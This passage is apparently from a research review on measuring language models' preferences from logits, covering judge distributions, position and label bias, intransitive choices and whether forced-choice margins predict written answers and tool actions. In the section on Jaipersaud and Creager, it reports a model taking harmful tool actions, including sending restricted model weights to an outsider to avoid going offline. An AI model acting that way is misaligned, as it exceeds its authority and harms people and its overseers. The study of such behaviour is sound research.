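Developers often use one language model to judge the responses of another, for example by rating them from 1 to 5. If 5 is the most likely rating for each of two responses, greedy decoding gives both a 5. But if the judge assigns more probability to low ratings for the second response, the probability-weighted average ratings might be 3.84 and 3.31, which ranks the first response higher.

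That example comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the average of the distribution with its most likely value for four judge models, using pairs of responses where people had marked the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

Using the average rating instead of the most likely one helped mostly by breaking ties. When GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 9 on a dataset called RewardBench, its most likely ratings tied for 17% of the pairs. A tie counts as half right, but the average rating was 72% accurate on those pairs. This should raise overall accuracy by 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual rise was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

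The probabilities also help when a judge's verdict changes after the two responses are swapped. If the judge picks whichever response comes first, its two verdicts cancel out, but it may still give the first position a higher probability when the better response is there. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, instead of taking the most likely verdict for each order and then combining the two.

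The distribution of a judge's verdicts narrows if the judge reasons first. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose between two responses instead of rating them, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. In 30 of 40 comparisons where the judges gave ratings, the average rating was more accurate without reasoning. But small judges choosing directly between two responses often did better with reasoning. On MT-Bench, a second test set, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it.

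The spread shrinks because the final logits depend on the reasoning the model has just written. Suppose 60 of 100 lines of reasoning lead to A and 40 to B, and after each one the model gives the answer it reached a probability of 0.99. Reading the logits after one line of reasoning gives 0.99 for either A or B, but the overall probability of A is about 0.60. To estimate this, a researcher has to sample many lines of reasoning and average the probabilities. Wang and colleagues generated only one line of reasoning per judgement, using greedy decoding, so their spreads leave out this variation. Miller recommends next-token probabilities only for questions the model answers without reasoning first.

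### When a sampled answer is enough

If the only question is which option a model picks, the logits may add very little. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the right moral for a fable out of five. On 100 fables, it compared the letter the model produced at temperature 1 with the letter that had the highest log-probability in the same run.

| Model | Accuracy of the sampled letter | Accuracy of the most probable letter |
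|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The differences are within the variation between runs. At temperature zero the two methods always agree, because sampling then picks the most probable letter. At temperature 1, sampling would often have picked a different letter if the models had spread their probability over several. The similar accuracies suggest that it seldom did, although 100 fables are too few to rule out a difference of one or two percentage points.

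Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident an answer is. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank several responses at once, the most likely ranking and the probabilities were about equally accurate (86.1% and 86.4% on one dataset). But the probabilities were closer to the reference judgements, with a mean squared error of 0.087 against 0.138. Samples are enough to find a clear winner, but logits help with close comparisons, rare answers and estimates of how large a difference is.

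### Does a larger probability mean a stronger preference?

A larger margin means that the model chooses the option more reliably under that prompt. If "preference" means only a tendency to choose, the preference is stronger. But a larger margin does not necessarily mean that the model represents the favoured option as much better, or that choosing it makes a large difference to the outcome.

Kim and No (2026) give a counterexample in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*. They studied the first token of a model's solution to a maths problem, such as "First", "Let" or "To". For each problem, they listed the 20 most probable first tokens, forced the model to start with one of them, and let it finish normally.

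The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 0.0000003. That is a ratio of about three million to one, or a logit difference of roughly 15. The model solved 96.66% of the problems with the first opening and 96.63% with the twentieth. In the eight other combinations of model and dataset that Kim and No list, the top opening was between about a thousand and 14 million times more probable than the twentieth, while accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

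In the base version of Gemma, before instruction tuning, the probabilities were more even, and accuracy fell from 70.01% with the first opening to 55.30% with the twentieth. Later training made the distribution much sharper, and the difference in accuracy disappeared. Kim and No can't say which stage of training was responsible, but they describe one way it could happen. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards every token of a successful solution, including an opening word that contributed nothing. The most common opening appears in more successful solutions than any other, so it receives the most reward. In their training runs, its probability rose steadily.

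The model's strong habit of starting with "To" shows that we can't infer high stakes from a high probability alone. It doesn't show that the margin between two portfolios is also a habit, since nobody asked the model to rank opening words as outcomes. Comparing margins between models is risky for the same reason. Suppose training doubled every logit, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. Margins of 0.5 and 1.0 would become 1.0 and 2.0, and the model's preferences would look twice as strong, although their order and relative sizes would be unchanged. Within one model, it is reasonable to say that one margin is twice another. Before saying that an instruction-tuned model prefers X more strongly than its base version does, a researcher should check whether its other margins have grown too.

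## How much of the measured preference comes from the way the question is put?

A logit margin can favour an option for reasons unrelated to what the option offers. The model may favour whichever option is listed first or labelled A. It may also tend to write one of the answer words whatever the question is, or the phrasing of the question may favour one answer. To detect any one of these effects, a researcher varies its source and holds the others fixed, which takes more prompts than simply swapping the options.

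### Position, letter, word and wording

In the earlier example of swapped options, the preference was 0.5, and the bias of 1.0 towards the first option could have come from its place or from the letter A. Two further prompts that list B above A show how much belongs to each. Suppose they give margins of 0.9 and 0.1, alongside the original 1.5 and −0.5:

| Margin for X | X has the letter A | X has the letter B |
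|---|---|---|
| X listed first | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| X listed second | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The top row is 1.4 higher than the bottom row on average, so first place adds 0.7 and second place subtracts 0.7. The left column is 0.6 higher than the right, so the letter A adds 0.3. The mean of all four is still 0.5. If the letter bias is about the same for every question, a researcher can estimate it on a small sample of questions and subtract it from the margins of the rest, which avoids most of the extra prompts.

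Researchers found position bias early on, when they gave models opinion surveys. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner in which randomising the order of the answers moved the models' apparent opinions towards an even split. Much of the seeming disagreement between models came from position bias.

The choice of labels can also affect a model's answers in ways that swapping the labels does not reveal. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B model to answer multiple-choice questions through the logits of capital letters. The model scored 76.1% on Belebele, a reading test that was not in the training data. When Rastogi changed only the labels at evaluation, accuracy fell to 72.3% with number words, 67.4% with lowercase letters and 59.3% with symbols.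 Part of the drop occurred because the model had not been fine-tuned on the new labels, but a second model fine-tuned on lowercase letters still reached only 69.2%, although it did as well as the first on the kinds of question both had trained on. Rastogi attributes the difference to what the model learned about labels in its original training.

This is a different problem from a bias towards one letter. With a poor set of codes, the logits seem to carry less of what the model has worked out from the text, and averaging over orders can't put it back. Belebele has right answers, so the loss shows up as lower accuracy. A preference question has none, and the same loss could pass for weak preferences. (How large the effect is in bigger models, or in models without this fine-tuning, is an open question.)

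When the options are words instead of letters, the model's liking for a word gets into the margin as well. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4 E4B two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One document was a recent team update and the other an older official guideline. Fitch measured $e$, the log-probability of "Waterfall" minus that of "Agile", in four versions of the prompt:

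| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Older, recommends Agile | Recent, recommends Waterfall |
| $e_2$ | Recent, recommends Waterfall | Older, recommends Agile |
| $e_3$ | Older, recommends Waterfall | Recent, recommends Agile |
| $e_4$ | Recent, recommends Agile | Older, recommends Waterfall |

Each influence then has its own pattern of signs:

$$\text{word} = \frac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4}{4}, \quad \text{framing} = \frac{e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4}{4}, \quad \text{position} = \frac{e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4}{4}$$

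The remaining combination, $(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4)/4$, should be close to zero, and a large value would mean there was a flaw in the design. Suppose the four measurements are 1.3, 1.9, −0.1 and −0.7. The liking for "Waterfall" is then 0.6, the pull of the recent document is 1.0, and the position effect is −0.3, which favours whatever comes first. Swapping only the two documents would give just $e_1$ and $e_2$, whose mean of 1.6 adds the liking for the word to the pull of the document. In a pilot without the full crossing, Fitch found that word liking alone produced a spurious swing of 1.58, though the pilot data did not meet the study's quality rules.

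In the condition that Fitch considers cleanest, framing moved the margin by 1.05, and position moved it by 0.27 in favour of the first document. These are distances from a neutral midpoint, so reversing the framing changes the margin by about 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about eight. This framing effect is the main result for someone studying how models weigh sources, but it is another distortion to remove for someone who wants to know whether the model favours Agile over Waterfall.

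The size of the position effect depended heavily on wording. Across ten ways of presenting the same disagreement, the first document's advantage ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Part of that range may be an artefact, because Fitch averaged over two arrangements of the wording when the documents were worded differently, but only one arrangement was possible when they were worded identically. Even across the four conditions with identical wording, though, the advantage ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The study covers one model and 13 pairs of project-management words, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other settings. Still, the variation is a good reason not to estimate a bias with one template and subtract it from margins measured with another, including when using the shortcut for letter bias.

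Rankings as a whole appear less sensitive to wording. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, and replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions. The two findings are compatible because a list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike will keep roughly the same order even if wording shifts every margin by one or two, but a shift of that size can easily reverse a close pair.

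### Is always picking the first option a way to express indifference?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* noticed that in several comparisons the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. They argued that a model that picks the first option regardless of its content has shown no preference, so the measured utilities might be weak, or even just a product of such habits. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that some models express indifference by always picking A or always picking B when the prompt forces a choice.

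Their clearest example is a choice between money and a car. In both orders, GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and chose $10,000 over the car. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. So the order decided its choice only at the middle sum, where it may have been indifferent between the money and the car. They also fitted utility models with and without averaging over the two orders, and the models fitted with averaging predicted held-out choices much better.

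A constant bias toward the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose the first option always gets a bonus of 1.5, and the real margin for the money over the car is −3 at $1,000, 0.5 at $3,000 and 3 at $10,000. At $1,000 the margins in the two orders are −1.5 and −4.5, so the car wins both times. At $10,000 they are 4.5 and 1.5, so the money wins both times. At $3,000 they are 2.0 and −1.0, so whichever option comes first wins. This imaginary model chooses by position exactly where GPT-4o did, even though it slightly prefers the $3,000 to the car. The better fit doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent either. A constant bonus can override only small preferences, so recording the overridden pairs as 50–50 would be roughly right even if the model had a slight preference.

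With the logits of an open model, several observations would tell the two accounts apart.

- If the lock expresses indifference, the bias should be large for close pairs and small for the others. If the model just has a bias, it should be about the same for all pairs.
- The researcher could raise the sum from $2,000 to $4,000 in small steps. A constant bias predicts a mean margin that climbs steadily through the locked range and crosses zero at one particular sum. Indifference over the whole range predicts a mean margin that stays near zero throughout.
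- The prompt could offer "no preference" as a third answer, in each position and under each letter. An indifferent model should move its probability there for the locked pairs and leave the others alone.
- A lock on factual questions that the model answers correctly in other formats would be hard to describe as indifference at all.

Mazeika and colleagues worked from sampled letters, so their appendix contains no logit margins. At $1,000 and $10,000, GPT-4o kept choosing the same option when the order was swapped, which refutes the claim that it has no preference between money and cars. But the evidence doesn't show that models have learned to signal neutrality by choosing the same letter in both orders. In low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. Because the template always lists A first, we can't tell whether the models favour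 a letter or a position.

### What averaging over orders hides

Averaging over both answer orders can make a model locked to one answer position look indifferent. The last column below shows the share of X answers from sampling both orders equally.

| Model | Margin, X first | Margin, X second | Mean margin | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Locked to first place, no preference | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0.50 |
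| Locked to first place, prefers X | 7 | −5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The share is the same for all three models. The mean margin distinguishes the model with a hidden preference from the other two. Distinguishing those two from each other requires looking at the two margins separately.

Won and colleagues call this condition position lock and looked for it in nine commercial models. They posed 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as trade-offs between values at work, and sampled 40 one-letter answers to each, half with the options in each order. They scored each model from 0 (an even split between the options on every dilemma) to 1 (the same option every time on each dilemma). On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, so it chose each option exactly half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave mostly the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas and scored 0.06, so an auditor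 who saw only the score would think the model had no leanings.

Some apparent locks are due to chance. If a model is indifferent and its 20 answers in each order are like fair coin tosses, the same letter wins in both orders in about 34% of dilemmas, or 6 of 18. Opus has 11 apparent locks, which is above that level, but Claude Sonnet 5 has 9, which is not clearly above it. Reading the logits would distinguish indifference from a lock, because the probability of "A" would be close to 0.5 in both orders for an indifferent model, and either close to 0 in both or close to 1 in both for a locked one.

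The number of locks also depended on how Won and colleagues accessed the model and whether reasoning was switched on. Opus was locked on 11 dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line client, 7 through the plain API, and 4 with reasoning, which is no more than expected by chance. Across these three setups, its score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 and then stayed level. With reasoning, DeepSeek's locks fell from 18 to 4 and its score rose to 0.63.

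This counts against treating every lock as settled indifference. Reasoning might create a preference that wasn't there before, and Won and colleagues avoid calling the reasoned answers the models' true values. But Opus's score was nearly twice as high through the API as through the client, with reasoning off in both, so something about the client lowered it. The system prompt is a plausible cause. Adding a system prompt typical of AI agents to the API shifted Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average, although it did not reproduce the client's pattern of answers.

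### Varying one quantity

Improving one of the options and checking that the model chooses it at least as often is a stronger test than repeating the question. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built this test from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. For each of 100 outcomes, they used a ladder of seven statements that differ in one desirable or undesirable property, ordered from worst to best. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, ten times with each option first. If a model prefers a step to an outside statement, it should also prefer every higher step to that statement.

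When the models compared two steps of a ladder side by side, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. When each step was compared with an outside statement instead, only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose or stayed level all the way up. The rest had at least one dip, where an improved outcome won less often than the one below it. Across 16 configurations, the share of curves without a dip ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised this share for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, most of all for the smallest (from 25.3% to 58.2%), but lowered it for the instruction-tuned GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't always do better, as the middle GPT-5.4 model had a higher share than the largest.

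That is a problem for the claim that larger models have more coherent values. A utility fitted to a fixed list can predict the choices on that list well and still fail when one of the items is improved. The count of unbroken curves is a flawed measure, though, because a flat curve passes. The curve is flat if the model always picks the option listed first, since the item then wins half its comparisons at every step, and it is also flat if the model rejects all seven steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the most unbroken curves, but it also has the fewest with a statistically reliable upward trend (58%, compared with 87% for the GLM base model). Ajayi and colleagues scored that base model from log-probabilities, which may show small dips that whole answers at temperature zero would hide.

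For a test on logits, the size of the dips matters more than whether there are any. Each step changes the option's wording as well as its value, so a dip of 0.1 may come only from the change in wording.

### Noise, or several orderings at once?

A model may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A after a researcher controls for order, letter and wording. The usual explanation is random noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes instead that the model's answers come from a mixture of rankings, each internally consistent. Such a mixture can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it chooses A over B in two thirds of its answers, and likewise B over C and C over A.

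Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models to compare all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, both orders and random identifiers in place of A and B. They then tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, it picks $i$ over $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than a single ranking with noise would allow, even with the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

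The rule holds only if the noise is the same for every option, which the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* does not assume. If $i$, $j$ and $k$ have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 4, the model picks $i$ over $j$ 94% of the time, $j$ over $k$ 60% and $i$ over $k$ only 69%. This breaks the rule even though a single ranking produced all three percentages. A Thurstone model can't produce a true cycle of majorities, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, whatever its variances. The number of such cycles is therefore better evidence against a single utility scale than the broken rule is.

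To look for the rankings themselves, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(u_{ik}-u_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of ranking $k$, $u_{ik}$ is the utility of option $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model picks at random. The fit could use up to five rankings and was tested on pairs it had not seen. In most cases the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, whereas DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. The last number is doubtful because the method became unreliable at five rankings in trials on artificial data.

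A mixture of rankings describes many of these models better than independent noise does, but it doesn't show that a model contains several competing sets of preferences. Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where the differences reflect inconsistent estimates rather than different values. Two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues also concede that noise affecting related comparisons together could look like a mixture, and that no evidence beyond the choices themselves yet confirms the rankings.

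Logits from single questions can't show whether a model has one undecided ranking or switches between two decided rankings that disagree, because both can produce a probability of 0.6. A researcher could test this by having the model answer several comparisons in one conversation. If the model settles on one ranking per conversation, its answers should agree more within conversations than across them, though the influence of earlier answers on later ones may also produce this pattern.

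### What a report of logit preferences should include

A reader should expect to find:

- The margins in both orders as well as their mean, and the share of pairs in which the same letter or place wins both times. If the answers are samples, the report should compare this share with what coin-tossing would give.
- Some prompts that list B above A, and at least one other set of labels.
- For options that are words, a version of the prompt with each word in each role.
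- Several paraphrases, with the biases calculated afresh for each one.
- The off-option mass or refusal rate for each question. Won and colleagues discovered that their own software had pulled an "A" or "B" out of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals on one dilemma, which made it look locked when it had declined to answer.
- A test that improves one option by degrees, with the overall slope and the size of any dips.
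- The utility model's accuracy on pairs left out of the fit, and the number of cycles that remain when wording and order are fixed.
- The exact model version, the system prompt, the client or API, and whether reasoning was on.

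## Does the preference in the logits match what the model says and does?

A logit margin describes one token, but people read whole replies, and many now let models act through software tools. A margin that favours option A is of little use if the model then argues for B or acts on B.

### The first letter and the written answer

Soon after chat models became common, researchers noticed a mismatch between the preference in the logits and the model's written answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of getting a multiple-choice answer from six chat models. The first took the option letter with the highest log-probability at the start of the reply. The second let the model write its reply by greedy decoding, then used a classifier to decide which option the model had chosen or whether it had refused. The questions came from MMLU, a knowledge test, and a set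 of 414 survey questions about public issues. Each question appeared ten times with the options shuffled.

| Model | Letter and reply disagree (MMLU) | Accuracy of the reply | Accuracy of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
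| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

On the survey questions, the disagreement for the Llama 2 models ranged from 66.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest.

Greedy decoding can contradict the most probable letter because the reply often doesn't begin with a letter. Suppose C is the most probable letter, but "Sure" is more probable still. The letter method gives C, while the model writes "Sure!", works through the question and may choose A. This is an extreme case of the off-option mass problem.

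Refusals have the same effect. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions, but the letter method still assigned it an opinion on them. Much of the mismatch, though, was unrelated to refusals. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Showing a sample answer in the prompt often increased it. After an example that ended in "Answer: C", the top letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly.

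In *Look at the Text*, the same group (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) then tested which measure was more stable. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words and reordered the options, and computed the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same one. When the options were reordered, the entropy was 0.87 with the letter method and 0.56 with the written answer for Google's Gemma 7B, 1.04 and 0.68 for Llama 2 7B, and 0.52 with both for Mistral 7B v0.2. Mistral's letters and replies disagreed on only 10% of questions, compared with more than half for the other two models, so the letters were unreliable mainly in the models that didn't start their replies with them.

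After a standard correction for position bias, the letter probabilities of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B were still more biased than their written answers. Reading the probabilities at a later token helped a little. Gemma usually opened with "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, but even there the letter was less stable than the written answer.

These models are old and mostly small, so current ones may not show the same rates. The cause is general, though, and later researchers usually deal with it by writing the start of the answer themselves. Jaipersaud and Creager end each forced-choice prompt with "Final answer:", and *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "The correct answer is (". When Duan and colleagues placed this opening after the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the most probable letter matched the model's written answer in every case they checked.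 But supplying the opening keeps the model from writing a refusal, so it still makes sense to sample some full replies to the same questions.

### From a letter to an action

Agreement between the letter a model chooses and the sentence it writes is a fairly weak test, since both are answers to a question. Jaipersaud and Creager also examined the preference in tool calls, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

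Pairing 14 goals with 18 harms gave 252 conflicts in which the model must either do the harm or lose the goal. The goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the harms range from delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die.

The first result concerns the margins alone. To predict the margin for goal $i$ and harm $j$, Jaipersaud and Creager combined their Bradley-Terry scales of goal importance and harm severity, which come from comparisons that never set a goal against a harm:

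$$d_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

$G_i$ and $H_j$ are the positions on the two scales, and only $\alpha$, $\beta_G$ and $\beta_H$ are fitted to the conflicts. On conflicts left out of the fit, the equation explained 55.8% of the variance ($R^2 = .558$), compared with 23.4% for importance alone and 30.2% for severity alone. $R^2$ barely dropped when every conflict involving a particular goal (.544) or a particular harm (.557) was withheld.

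In an additive model, a more important goal raises the margin by the same amount whatever harm it requires. Giving each category of harm, such as coercion or deception, its own offset raised $R^2$ only to .590, although safety training might have made some categories count for more than their severity implies. Estimating a separate effect for each goal and each harm raised it to .810. So addition describes these margins well, but the two scales miss much of the effect of individual goals and harms. These results show that the model's letters in one set of questions are related to its letters in another, but they don't yet involve any behaviour.

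Jaipersaud and Creager tested this in two stages. The model first answered the forced choice with one letter. They then sent a second message that told it to act, with one tool that carried out the harm and one that declined, and said it could keep its earlier answer or reconsider. The model sampled the letter itself in some runs, while in others the researchers inserted the letter for either the harmful or the non-harmful option, regardless of what the model would have chosen.

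If $q_1$ is the chance of a harmful action after a harmful letter and $q_0$ the chance after a refusal, the overall chance at temperature $\tau$ is

$$P(\text{harm}) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\sigma(d/\tau)$$

The estimates were $q_1 = .981$ and $q_0 = .034$. In raw counts, the harmful action followed 2,483 of 2,520 inserted harmful letters and 71 of 2,520 inserted refusals. At the experiment's temperature of 0.7, a margin of 0.5 gives the harmful letter a probability of 0.67, and the formula also predicts a harmful action 67% of the time. The same two constants worked for nearly all conflicts.

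The logits and behaviour match almost perfectly here, but I think it is more accurate to say that the letter predicts the action than that the preference does.

The researchers inserted letters independently of the margin, so they could check whether a model that leaned strongly against a harm would back out when the harmful letter was already in its transcript. It rarely did, and mostly followed whatever answer was already there. The letter improved the prediction by 0.592 nats per response, and adding the margin, the type of goal and the type of harm improved it by only another 0.013. The margin matters here because it sets how often the model writes each letter. The experiment can't show what the model would do if nobody had asked it to choose first.

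### When the question becomes a situation

Jaipersaud and Creager therefore put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and measured the margin again. The new margins fell close to a line:

$$d_{\text{scenario}} = -7.53 + 1.10\, d_{\text{plain}}$$

The slope is near 1, so the scenario moved most margins towards refusal by a similar amount. A plain margin of 4, or a 98% chance of the harmful letter, becomes about −3.1, or a 4% chance. The order of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of .69. A plain forced choice can therefore give a rough idea of which conflicts are riskiest, but the sign of its margin is a poor predictor of what the model will choose in a scenario.

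They then kept the scenarios but changed how the model responded. A second model judged whether each response carried out the harm, refused, or did neither. In the last three conditions, the tested model worked through a simulated mailbox with eight messages and several tools.

| Form of response | Responses that harm or refuse | Harmful share of those | Harmful share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
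| Letter, read from the logits | 100% by design | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Free text | 92% | 52% | 47.8% |
| Single tool call | 87% | 85% | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful action stated | 77% | 59% | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with only the facts shown | 59% | 43% | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, where the model must find the facts | 16% | 18% | 2.8% |

The letter probability covers only harm and refusal, so the middle column is the fair comparison. On that measure, the harmful share rises from 37.5% with letters to 85% with a tool call.

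The logits can differ sharply from what the model says and does. In one conflict, the model can avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights to an unauthorised outsider. In the plain forced choice, the letter for the harmful action had an average probability of 0.84. In the scenario, that probability fell below 0.001 in all ten versions of the prompt. Yet when the model answered the same scenario in words, it chose the harmful action ten times out of ten, and it did so again with tool calls.

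The forced-choice and free-text results may differ partly because of how the act is described. The forced-choice prompt ends by naming the action, "Transfer proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outside party". In the free-text version, the model names its own action, and in one reply it chose to send "the Orion checkpoint bundle" to an accreditation panel's mailbox. The scenario describes the bundle as containing restricted weights, but no label repeats this when the model chooses. Adding the same label to the free-text prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the response format.

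The 2.8% in the last row is not very reassuring, because 84% of those runs ended without either harm or refusal. A model that searched the mailbox more effectively might refuse more often, or do more harm. The judge's labels are also imperfect. One researcher's labels matched them on 25 of 30 runs overall, but on only 6 of 10 in the condition where the facts were shown and the harmful action was not. The harmful share clearly falls across the three mailbox conditions for these 94 conflicts, but this may not hold for other goals and harms.

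These results all come from one model, which answers without reasoning first. The same method would work on other open models, but the numbers might be different.

### Utilities that do not work as incentives

In those experiments, the choice and the action concern the same conflict. A stronger claim is that a preferred outcome motivates the model to work harder to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this claim with seven models.

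They first fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's pairwise choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, for outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, animals saved and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for.

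The version with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. A larger gap in utility didn't raise the win rate, and the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving a thousand lives than for a competition with no stated prize. Essays also showed no reliable effect when the models could reason first.

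Zhou and Ackerman also tried a direct appeal to make an effort, which won 76.8% of comparisons and had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. This ruled out two explanations for the null result, that the models were already writing as well as they could and that the judges couldn't see the difference. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. Offering to fund something harmful made the writing worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons with writing for a competition with no outcome. So the stakes described in the prompt do affect the models' writing, at least in some cases.

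Three of the four kinds of outcome were lives saved, so a low-ranked outcome was usually still a good one. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether a model writes better for a cause it ranks high than for another worthy cause. That is a reasonable test of whether the rankings are desires, and the rankings failed it. But the comparison between good and harmful causes gave a different result, which leaves a gap in the argument. Refusal training may explain that difference better than any utility does, since the researchers chose the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them.

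These results count heavily against treating the utilities as goals that the model pursues elsewhere, though they don't show that the utilities are wrong as a summary of its choices. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted which charities a model recommended and some of its refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice about donations is closer than translation quality to the original question of which outcome is better.

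### Choices that the model has to carry out

*AI Revealed Preferences*, by a different group (Wang and colleagues), tested choice and behaviour in the same response. Twenty models named one of two tasks on the first line and then had to do it. The choices were letters sampled at temperature 1, not logits, but a fitted Bradley-Terry model with a term for position bias puts them on the same log-odds scale as a logit margin.

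One experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even at the same output length. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose between Quora-style questions and avoided those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such questions were rated 310 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to a margin of about −1.8, or odds of 6 to 1 against choosing them.

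Wang and colleagues call these preferences "revealed" because the model faces the consequences of its choice. A person who chooses the longer list of sums has to spend more time working. It is unclear whether a model bears any comparable burden, and it writes its choice before doing any of the work. In none of the three experiments did the same models also choose without having to do the task afterwards, so we can't tell whether the prospect of the work changed their answers. In the experiment on occupational tasks, the software also cut off the work after 300 tokens, though the models weren't told about this limit.

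The design is still useful for interpreting logits because, when the first line decides which task the model performs, the margin on that line directly predicts the model's behaviour in that setting. It doesn't follow that the model will do the chosen task better, and Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason to test that separately.

### Before or after the reasoning?

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The first token after the prompt then begins the reasoning, so the logits of "A" and "B" at that position are no more informative than they were when they ranked behind "Sure". The researcher can supply the opening of an answer so that the model chooses at once, or wait until the reasoning ends and read the logits of the letters there. The two methods measure different things, because only the second includes the effect of the reasoning.

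With reasoning, the probability that the model answers "A" to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ runs over every chain of reasoning the model might write. A reading before the reasoning gives $P(A \mid x, r)$ for an empty chain, which a reasoning model almost never produces on its own. Nothing requires this number to be close to the sum.

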